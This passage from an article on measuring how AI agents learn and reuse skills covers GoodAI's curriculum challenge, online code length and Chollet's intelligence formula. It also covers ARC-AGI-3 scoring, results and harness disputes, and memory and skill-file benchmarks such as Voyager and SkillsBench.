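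But the test was also bad at showing what weak agents could do. Agents had to pass the tasks in order, so one that got stuck on the first task could not show whether it could learn the others. If a curriculum has 20 tasks and an agent has a 90% chance of passing each one it reaches, it will complete only about eight on average, or 40% of the curriculum. With an 80% chance, it will complete about four, or 20%. An agent that scores near 25% might therefore be able to learn most of the tasks if it could skip a few. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which is doubtful when tasks build on each other.

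The first steps were also hard for people. Frank Buss, a programmer who commented on Rosa's launch post, tried the simplest task by hand, a version of the guessing game with ten letters, and understood the rule only when he read the code. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some of the company's human testers had not got through the initial tasks either, although at least one person had solved each task in the curriculum. People found the more advanced tasks easier because they could use what they already knew. These tests didn't use the scrambler, so they don't show that people could have solved the scrambled version.

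Other contests have separated agents better by giving credit for small improvements. In Unity's Obstacle Tower Challenge, an agent's score depended on how many floors of a tower it climbed. *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* reports that the best agent averaged 19.4 floors on unseen versions of the tower, while people with no experience of video games averaged 15. The six best agents all climbed more than ten.

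Some evidence also points to technical obstacles. GoodAI itself blamed the 256-value interface for needless difficulties. An agent that tries bytes one by one until it finds the right one needs 128.5 attempts on average, compared with 48 if only the 95 printable characters are allowed. Instances that ended too soon would have made this worse.

GoodAI's results don't show how much each of these factors contributed. The low scores show that none of the eight agents could learn gradually under these conditions, but they are weak evidence about how far the methods of 2017 were from learning to learn. Running the same agents with the simpler interface and more time would have helped, because any improvement would have been due to the changes in the test. GoodAI also published only the tasks that agents had solved, so that it could reuse the rest in a later round, which never took place. Outsiders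 therefore can't examine the tasks on which the agents got stuck.

### Feedback and secrecy

A leaderboard might have brought more agents to the General AI Challenge, because contestants who can watch their scores rise have a reason to keep going. OpenAI's Retro Contest used one to rank agents that played the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. According to OpenAI's *Retro contest results*, 229 of the 923 registered teams, or about one in four, submitted a solution. The General AI Challenge received fewer than three submissions per 100 people registered. The difference may have other causes, such as the popularity of the game.

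Even a secret test becomes less reliable when it is used to score many submissions. ARC Prize runs a contest based on Chollet's colored-grid puzzles. Its original private set of 100 puzzles had stayed the same since 2019 and had been used to score about 10,000 submissions, which the organizers considered a risk. Even if nobody learns anything about the puzzles from the scores, the best score will be partly luck. If 10,000 agents each had a 20% chance of solving any given puzzle, the best of them would get about 36 of the 100 right. Real submissions are not independent, but the example shows why a record score on an old test needs confirmation on new tasks.

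Keeping a test secret doesn't guarantee that it measures the right ability, either. In the first contest with these puzzles, in 2020, teams solved 49% of the private tasks between them, all using some form of brute-force program search. ARC Prize concludes that many of the puzzles carry little useful information about general intelligence.

The Animal-AI Olympics, which GoodAI supported, used a compromise. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, contestants knew only the names and brief descriptions of ten test categories, such as "object permanence". They could try their agents on 300 representative problems but saw only one score per category, so they could tell which abilities their agent lacked but not which problems it had failed.

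### Measuring learning speed by the length of a code

Most scores describe how good a model is after training. Yogatama and colleagues argue that a model learns in a more desirable way if it reaches 90% accuracy after 100 examples and never improves further than if it needs a million examples to reach 90% and then levels off at 92%. They measure this difference with the *online code length*, the number of bits needed to transmit all the correct answers with the help of a model that is still learning.

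Suppose Alice has a list of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of an untrained model. Alice sends the first answer without any help from the model, both train their copies on it, and she then uses the model's predictions to encode the second answer. They train on that answer too and continue to the end of the list. The better the model predicts an answer, the fewer bits Alice has to send. The total is

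ℓ = log<sub>2</sub>|Y| − Σ log<sub>2</sub> p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, W<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here |Y| is the number of possible answers, and the sum runs from the second example to the last. The term p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, W<sub>i−1</sub>) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer y<sub>i</sub> for question x<sub>i</sub> after training on all the earlier examples. W<sub>i−1</sub> are the model's weights at that point.

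The table applies this to two models that answer five true-or-false questions.

| Question | Fast learner's probability for the correct answer | Bits | Slow learner's probability for the correct answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.51 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.07 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.07 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Total | | 1.8 | | 3.1 |

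Both models end at 95%, so a final test would not distinguish them, but the fast learner has a much shorter code. A model that never learned anything would need 5 bits. Confident mistakes lengthen the code considerably, since giving the correct answer a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits.

Yogatama and colleagues split the SQuAD training questions into blocks of about 10,000 and retrained after each block, because retraining a large model after every example would take too long. They compared the ordinary versions of BERT and an older model, ELMo, with versions first trained on other language tasks, including other sets of questions.

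| Model | Final score on SQuAD | Online code length, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 102.4 |
| BERT after practice on other tasks | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo after practice on other tasks | 82.3 | 54.5 |

The extra practice barely changed the final scores but shortened BERT's code by 69% and ELMo's by 52%. Much of the reduction came from a head start. After practicing the other tasks, BERT scored 62.9 on SQuAD before it had seen any SQuAD examples, so it could help encode the first block, which the ordinary version could not do. Code length reflects both how well a model starts and how fast it improves, so a tester interested only in the speed of learning could leave out the first block or compare how quickly the later blocks get shorter.

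A model that starts badly may still score worse overall than one it later outperforms. The result also depends on the order of the examples, and the measure ignores the model's size and the resources used to train it. Yogatama and colleagues say the measure could include both.

The SQuAD experiment shows transfer to one new task. To test for learning to learn, a tester would have to calculate the model's code length for each task in a series and check whether it keeps falling relative to that of a new copy of the model.

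### Learning from examples in a prompt

Current language models can also learn without retraining, through what researchers call in-context learning. A user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the model applies the same rule to a new case without any change to its weights.

In the 2026 study by Mondorf and colleagues, the best language model, given three examples in its prompt, completed far more puzzles than the small model they trained on the same examples. The language model evidently already had something that made the three examples more useful. This could be a general way of learning from examples, knowledge of concepts such as "inside", or knowledge of similar puzzles from its training data. The models scored higher on the older, public puzzles, which makes the last explanation hard to dismiss.

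In Beger and colleagues' 2025 study, o3 stated wrong or unintended rules for some of its correct answers, which is another reason for caution.

Success on separate puzzles belongs to the first level of learning, because it doesn't show whether solving one puzzle helps with the next. A tester could check this by putting a series of related tasks into one prompt and counting how many examples the model needs for each. The baseline is easy to create, because the same model with an empty prompt is an exact copy that hasn't seen the earlier tasks. As in the reuse tests, another copy should get unrelated tasks. Here they should be the same length as the related ones, in case a longer prompt affects the model's answers. Scrambling the symbols differently for each task would make it harder for the model to recognize a task from its training data.

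The online code length suits this test well because language models already assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the tester can add up the bits for the successive answers in the prompt without retraining anything. If a model has learned to learn from the earlier tasks, the fifth task should have a shorter code in the long prompt than on its own, even when that task's rule is new. But the benefit doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the model or the software around it stores what it has learned.

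## Measuring how efficiently an agent learns a new game

A tester can find out whether an agent benefits from experience by comparing it with an untrained copy of itself. But a person and a language model don't start from the same point, and neither do models from two companies. If one learns a new task faster, it may have known more at the start. Chollet's formula for intelligence accounts for this by lowering each agent's score for its prior knowledge as well as for its practice.

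Without such a penalty, developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in the answers, as with the lookup table for the string task, or by adding training data. Chollet adds that a lookup program can handle situations it hasn't seen before by copying the action from the most similar situation in its records. With enough recorded play, such a program could master any video game, but more data from that game would never help it with a different one.

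### The formula, term by term

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet defines the intelligence of an agent as

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

The average runs over all tasks T in the chosen scope, and the sum runs over every course of practice C that gets the agent to the required skill. The probability of C is p<sub>C</sub>, GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. GD, P and E all depend on the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

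*Priors* (P) are the share of this solution that the agent's initial state already supplies. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch, but only 800 for someone who can copy freely from the initial state, P is 0.2.

*Experience* is the share that practice supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the agent. If practice supplies 500 bits, E is 0.5. In 100 steps of practice, only the first ten count for a fast learner that has absorbed everything by then, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

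*Generalization difficulty* (GD) is the share of the test solution that is still missing given the agent's initial state and the shortest program that would have been perfect during practice. If 300 of 1,000 bits are missing, GD is 0.3. In one of Chollet's examples, an agent learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores both numbers and copies the answer of the nearer one would be right, but it is longer. If the shortest program that is perfect in practice also passes the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the agent's score.

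For this agent, the fraction is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43. If its developers had built in all but 100 bits of the solution, P would be 0.9 and GD could be at most 0.1, so the fraction would be at most 0.11 even if the agent needed no practice. Built-in knowledge lowers the fraction both by raising P and by limiting GD.

| Term | Meaning | Can a tester measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks that count | The tester chooses it |
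| ω<sub>T</sub> | The value of being good at the task | The tester chooses it |
| θ<sub>T</sub> | The skill that counts as solving the task | The tester chooses it and can check whether the agent reaches it |
| p<sub>C</sub> | How likely a successful course of practice is | Roughly, by repeating the training |
| GD | How far the test goes beyond practice | Not exactly, though testers can use tasks that nobody has seen |
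| P | What the agent knew at the start | No |
| E | What practice taught it | Not exactly, though testers can count its actions or examples |

No program can find the shortest solution to every task, which is also why Legg and Hutter's measure cannot be computed. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only agents with similar priors, on the same tasks and at a skill level they can all reach. The tester then only has to compare how much experience each agent needed.

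The formula also leaves out reuse. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the agent starts every task with a blank state, although he says the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning. He defines the difficulty of getting from one task to another as the share of the second task's solution that the first task's solution doesn't provide, but testers cannot calculate this either.

### Games without instructions

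On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, its attempt to turn these ideas into an interactive test. The test consists of 135 small games. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though some games offer only some of these actions. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but nobody tells it what the actions do or what counts as winning.

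Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that even a random player may occasionally complete, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. *Tycho* (2026) describes one game, tr87, in which players work out rules for rewriting symbols. Level 4 introduces rules that apply in two stages, level 5 lets the player edit the rules, and level 6 requires both.

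The design handles the unmeasurable terms of the formula indirectly. To limit the effect of priors, the games require only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To maintain high generalization difficulty, ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and tries to make every game different. When its designers checked for overlap, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea that two tasks are close if the solution to one supplies much of the solution to the other.

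Experience is measured as the number of actions the agent takes. Reasoning and internal tool use don't count as actions, so the agent can think for any length of time between moves.

### The scoring rule

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level, it divides the human baseline *h*, a number of actions, by the number of actions *a* that the agent took, limits the result to 1.15, and squares it:

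S = min(1.15, h/a)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 1% for the level. A level the agent does not complete scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

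In this made-up game with six levels, the weights add up to 21.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 32 | 132.25% | 5.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 13.1, and dividing by 21 gives 62.4%. An agent can get at most 15/21, or 71.4%, for the first five levels, so the limit doesn't affect this score. ARC Prize's descriptions give different scores for level 4. The formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%, but the accompanying text caps each level at 115%. With the lower figure, the agent would get 59.1%.

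At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April 2026, changed this to the median player among those who completed the level, mainly because luck could determine the baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and the wrong one put the lowest action count out of reach. If two people happened to choose well, everyone else lost points for something unrelated to reasoning.

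ARC Prize also raised the limit on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one would still score below 100%. Together, the changes raised the scores of people and models by about half a percentage point.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. It calls this set semi-private because the games have to pass through the companies' servers. The scores below come from ARC Prize's reports and list of results.

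| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
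| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize does not state in the list which software it used for each model. GPT-6's listed score is 99.95%, close to the higher of Astra's two scores, so the later results probably also come from the more favorable setup. Small differences near the top mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

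Weaker models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 96.5% of the original grid puzzles in November but scored 2.55% on the games. A model that can infer a rule from examples someone else chose evidently can't always learn a game by exploring it.

Anyone can study the 25 public games and build a system around them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 29 July score of 100.0% on these games for Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati. Tycho lets a model delegate writing a simulation of the game, which the system tests against what has happened so far and uses for planning. ARC Prize does not treat public scores as evidence of progress toward AGI. To show why, it released software that completes the public games by replaying human moves.

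It is also unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The technical report describes the public games as deliberately easier, but ARC Prize calls them harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report's description, but models may also be more familiar with the public games.

### How models fail, and how the successful ones play

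ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models playing public games. ARC Prize used AI coding tools to look for errors, checked the findings by hand, and found three common problems.

The most frequent failure was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to turn the container the right way before pouring. Models also treated new games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

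The third problem matters most for a curriculum, because a model could complete a level without learning what it was meant to teach. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, acting on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On level 2, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, the model kept using this assumption and never recovered.

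The model scored 2.04% on this game. Since ka59 has seven levels and their weights add up to 28, level 1 is worth at most about 3.6% before any bonus for speed. The model must therefore have earned about 57% for the level, which implies a human baseline of around 28 actions. Judged by this level alone, the model learned fairly efficiently, even though it misunderstood the game.

By contrast, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the setup that preserved its reasoning, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept track of objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they could finish, but found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

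The score no longer measures how far ahead such models are. It reaches its limit of 1.15 when an agent uses 13% fewer actions than the baseline, so an agent that uses half as many scores no higher. The score also doesn't account for money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game completed.

In Chollet's terms, these results show that the models need little experience with each game, but not how much they knew beforehand. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, which would raise P without changing the action count. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its older puzzles, intentionally or not. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning even though the prompt did not mention it. Action counts cannot show whether the same has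 happened with the games.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim it is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games and compared them with language models. The researchers call for new tests that challenge familiar assumptions and make players plan, experiment and recover from mistakes.

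### Does the score isolate reuse?

A low action count on the last level can mean that the agent reused what it had learned or worked out the level quickly from scratch. Comparing the agent with people doesn't show which happened, because the human players had also completed the earlier levels and nobody knows how much that helped them.

A tester could measure how much the earlier levels helped an agent by starting a fresh copy of it on the last level. Suppose the human baseline there is 60 actions and two agents each need 50 after playing the earlier levels, so they get the same score. If a fresh copy of the first agent needs 200 actions and a fresh copy of the second needs 55, the earlier levels saved the first agent 150 actions and the second only 5. The fresh copies would also have to learn the controls, so the tester should also run copies that have first played an unrelated game with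 the same controls. The official test doesn't include this comparison because every agent plays the levels once, in order.

Files that agents write while playing offer some evidence. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied seven runs on the public games. The agent could keep knowledge only in scripts and notes, though it could also read a complete log of the game. In the best run, it completed all 183 levels and scored 99.95%. Across the seven runs, one script called another 630 times, but only 33 of those calls involved a script from an earlier level.

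The agent did reuse work from earlier levels. When it reached level 6 of the game su15, it wrote a new simulation that kept five functions from the previous level's version unchanged and replaced four. The five described the rules of the game, and the four described things that had changed, such as the pieces on the board. Wu and colleagues can show that the agent carried knowledge from one level to the next, but not how many actions this saved. To measure that, they would have to delete the files and the log before the last level and see how many more actions the agent took.

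The closest existing test to this design uses Chollet's older grid puzzles. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, give an agent a series of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, each of which comes back several times with new grids. The agent pays for every wrong answer and every worked example it asks for. They run the same agent again with its memory wiped before each puzzle, and calculate

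L = (U<sub>0</sub> − U) / (U<sub>0</sub> − U*)

U is the average share of its budget that the agent uses, U<sub>0</sub> is the share it uses with its memory wiped, and U* is the share it would use if it used any budget only the first time it met each rule. If these are 30%, 50% and 10%, the agent has saved 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so L is 0.5.

GLM-5.3 Flash, running in ordinary agent software that let it keep notes, had an L of 0.12 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.36), so it may have learned nothing it could reuse. A much simpler program that only saved the examples and showed them to the model again reached 0.41. When Lenton and colleagues told the agent to save and check a program for each rule, L rose to 0.62. On rules it had not seen before, it saved little or nothing with either approach.

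This test separates memory from initial ability, which the ARC-AGI-3 score does not. But its rules don't build on one another, so researchers would still need to run a fresh agent on the last level to test whether earlier skills help with a harder task.

### The human baseline, the squared penalty and the software

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each game, out of about ten who usually tried it. The published figures for the public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

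A score of 100% is therefore well above average human performance. The baseline for a late level depends only on the people who reached it, and in the game sp80 only two of 12 players finished. ARC Prize replies that its claim is about whether people can solve the games, that its testers were members of the public with no special training, and that the median reflects typical play better than the second-best player did. The testers earned a bonus for finishing a game but not for using few actions, which may have made the baseline easier to beat. But models are not told how they will be scored either, so this does not obviously favor them.

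Squaring the ratio makes it hard to tell a slow learner from an agent that fails. In a six-level game, an agent that completes every level with three times the baseline number of actions scores 11%, while one that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 14%. ARC Prize defends the penalty by arguing that a simple ratio would be too generous to inefficient play, since it would give half the credit for taking twice as many actions.

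Models that scored below 1% in March must have failed most levels, because the penalty alone could not have lowered their scores that far. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just within this limit would still score 4%.

The most serious dispute is about the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize at first allowed only a very simple one because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software. According to its technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in a version of the game tr87 without special software and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on other public games. In bp35, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

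OpenAI objected that the simple harness handicapped the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Losing this information may also have caused some of the confusion that ARC Prize had seen in GPT-5.5.

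According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that software built for the test is not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but considers this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for both kinds of harness. In the standard harness, the model has to write down any information it will use later. The other uses the company's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarizing long conversations.

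ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups that differed in how much the model could remember, and gave it no extra tools or hints about the games in either. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every thinking-time setting. With notes alone, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting Astra's 99.9% to the software. Human players keep their train of thought between moves, so the scores with preserved reasoning are the fairer comparison with people. The notes-only scores show how well the model can decide for itself what will be worth knowing on the next level.

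## Testing reuse in agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model starts with too much knowledge for a tester to compare it with an untrained copy. The practical baseline is the same model with an empty memory, although the model's training data may include the tasks or very similar ones.

Agents built on language models also tend to store new skills outside the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes between the changes that experience can make to the model's weights and those it can make to the information that the surrounding software keeps from one task to the next. With the weights fixed, an agent can still learn by saving notes, worked examples, program code or *skill files*, which contain instructions for a type of task. Developers usually call these files "skills", but an agent can have a skill file and still fail the task it describes.

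### How Voyager stores and reuses a skill

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write programs, and builds up a library of the ones that work:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The agent runs it and reports what went wrong, for example that it needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the program.
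3. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to something else.
4. If the task is complete, the agent stores the program with a short description. It also stores an *embedding* of the description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. When a new task comes up, a smaller model drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The agent compares the embedding of this draft with the stored ones and retrieves the five closest programs.
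6. GPT-4 receives these programs in its prompt and can build them into a new, more complex one.

To test the library, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new Minecraft world with no possessions and gave it four tasks it had not done before. It had three attempts at each, with up to 50 rounds of prompting per attempt. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
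|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of the three attempts failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager used GPT-4 both with and without the library, so GPT-4's extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft can't explain the difference. The library mainly saved time, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. It also helped AutoGPT, a different agent, which failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

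The four tasks together took 43 fewer rounds with the library. Voyager's exploration runs lasted 160 rounds, so it would take about 15 tasks like these for a library from one run to save as many rounds as the run took. Wang and colleagues did not try a library of unrelated programs, which would have shown how much the agent gains just from seeing working Minecraft code.

### Replaying earlier solutions

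An agent can also skip the writing and reread records of its earlier successes. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks that involve searching a network of facts. The agent works through the tasks in a fixed order, with the records of its most recent successes in its prompt. It is compared with the same model without records. These are the success rates on the database tasks.

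| Model | No records | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 82% | 77% | 71% | 72% | Ran out of memory |

The small Llama model more than doubled its success rate with a single record. A model probably learns little about databases from one record, but the record shows how to format and submit an answer. Zheng and colleagues list wrong formats and missing final answers among the common failures. A record of an unrelated task in the same format might have helped almost as much. More records did not always help. On the operating-system tasks, the same model's success rate rose from 43% with no records to 50% with four or 16, then fell to 44% with 64.

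*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compares more than ten kinds of memory on sequences of tasks from existing datasets. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and updates its memory. The paper's own method, ReMem, lets the agent reorganize its stored records and discard unhelpful ones while it works. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average success rate on four sets of interactive tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house, was 24% for the basic agent and 78% for ReMem. On exam questions and single tool calls, the average rose only from 54% to 58%.

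Not all of the 54-point improvement on the interactive tasks comes from memory. ReAct, which has the model reason between actions but stores no procedures, already reached 57%. ReMem improved more on datasets whose tasks resembled one another. We would expect this if the agent was reusing its experience, but it also means a tester can raise the measured benefit by choosing similar tasks.

The order of the tasks also affects scores, so testers should try several orders. With Claude, ReMem averaged 77% on two of the interactive sets when the tasks went from easy to hard and 81% in the reverse order. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when the order was random.

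### Tasks the model cannot already know

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks with hidden structure that a model cannot know from its training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names. A column called "vrf", for example, records whether a purchase was verified. Some prices are also in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format.

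The other five tasks include poker and predicting sales. Asawa and colleagues run every system twice on each problem, once with its history and once without, and calculate

gain = (r<sub>with</sub> − r<sub>without</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>without</sub>)

Here r is the average reward and r<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward. An agent that scores 55% with its history and 40% without it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system tested also achieved about 25% of its possible gain.

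| Model | What the agent keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The full history, in its prompt | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that it writes itself | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | The full history, in its prompt | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts that the memory system Mem0 extracts and retrieves | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes that it writes itself | 7.8% | $14 |
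| GPT-5.4 | A playbook that the memory system ACE updates | 8.6% | $63 |

Keeping the full history in the prompt worked about as well as any of the memory systems, or better. This may not hold for longer sequences, because each task had only tens of problems and a full history eventually becomes too long for the prompt. A high gain also doesn't mean that an agent is good at the tasks. Sonnet with notes gained 18.2%, but it started so low that it finished only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with no history.

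*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to GoodAI's idea of a curriculum. Experts from many professions wrote 120 tasks with five levels each, and later levels draw on earlier work. In one task, an agent first lists which bug fixes affect a company's chip, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, and later adapts one of the fixes. Agents keep their notes and skill files throughout, while their models' weights stay fixed. Given one chance to revise failed work, the best of 17 model and harness combinations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

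As in the General AI Challenge, an agent that fails a level can't attempt the next one. If an agent had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would pass about 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. The low total therefore doesn't mean that the agent failed most of the work it attempted, or show how much earlier levels helped. But the developers can also start an agent at a later level with the files it needs, which would let them compare it with an agent that passed the earlier levels.

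### Skill files by people and by agents

The largest benefits come from skill files that people write. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, from finance to cybersecurity. Skill files written by human contributors raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a separate test of three of the combinations, the agents wrote their own files before solving each task, and their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no files. The agents sometimes never found their files, wrote files instead of working on the task, or wrote files that were wrong.

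These agents wrote their files for a single task, so the result doesn't show whether agents can write down useful lessons and apply them to later problems. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Six Claude and Gemini models wrote skill files from a task description and one example problem, using four methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the files on 100 problems from 20 types of task. It solved 10% with no files, 27% to 31% with the models' files, depending on the method, and 74.5% with human-written ones.

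Most of the 20 tasks come from SkillsBench, so a difference in subject matter can't fully explain why the models' files helped here. Zhong and colleagues chose and modified the tasks so that the agent usually failed without a skill file and could succeed with a human-written one. This makes the human files look better than they would on typical work. It also means that a bad model-written file can do little damage, because the agent would usually have failed anyway. *SkillAxe* (2026) also found a clear benefit from 69 model-written skill files on spreadsheet tasks.

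### A test with four conditions

One test can combine the comparisons in these benchmarks. A tester first lets an agent practice on a set of tasks and saves its memory. The same model then attempts new, related tasks under four conditions: with an empty memory, the saved memory, a memory from unrelated tasks, and human-written skill files. The unrelated memory should have the same format and length as the saved one and come from the same amount of practice. Suppose the success rates on 200 new tasks are as follows.

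| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Empty | 40% |
| From unrelated tasks | 44% |
| The agent's own | 55% |
| Human-written skill files | 70% |

Each difference between two conditions has its own meaning:

- *Own minus empty, 15 points.* This is the total benefit of the agent's memory, and the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to switch it on.
- *Unrelated minus empty, 4 points.* This is the benefit of having any memory at all, for example because it shows how to use the tools. It could also be negative if irrelevant text distracts the model.
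- *Own minus unrelated, 11 points.* This is the best estimate of how much the agent gained by reusing what it learned from related tasks.
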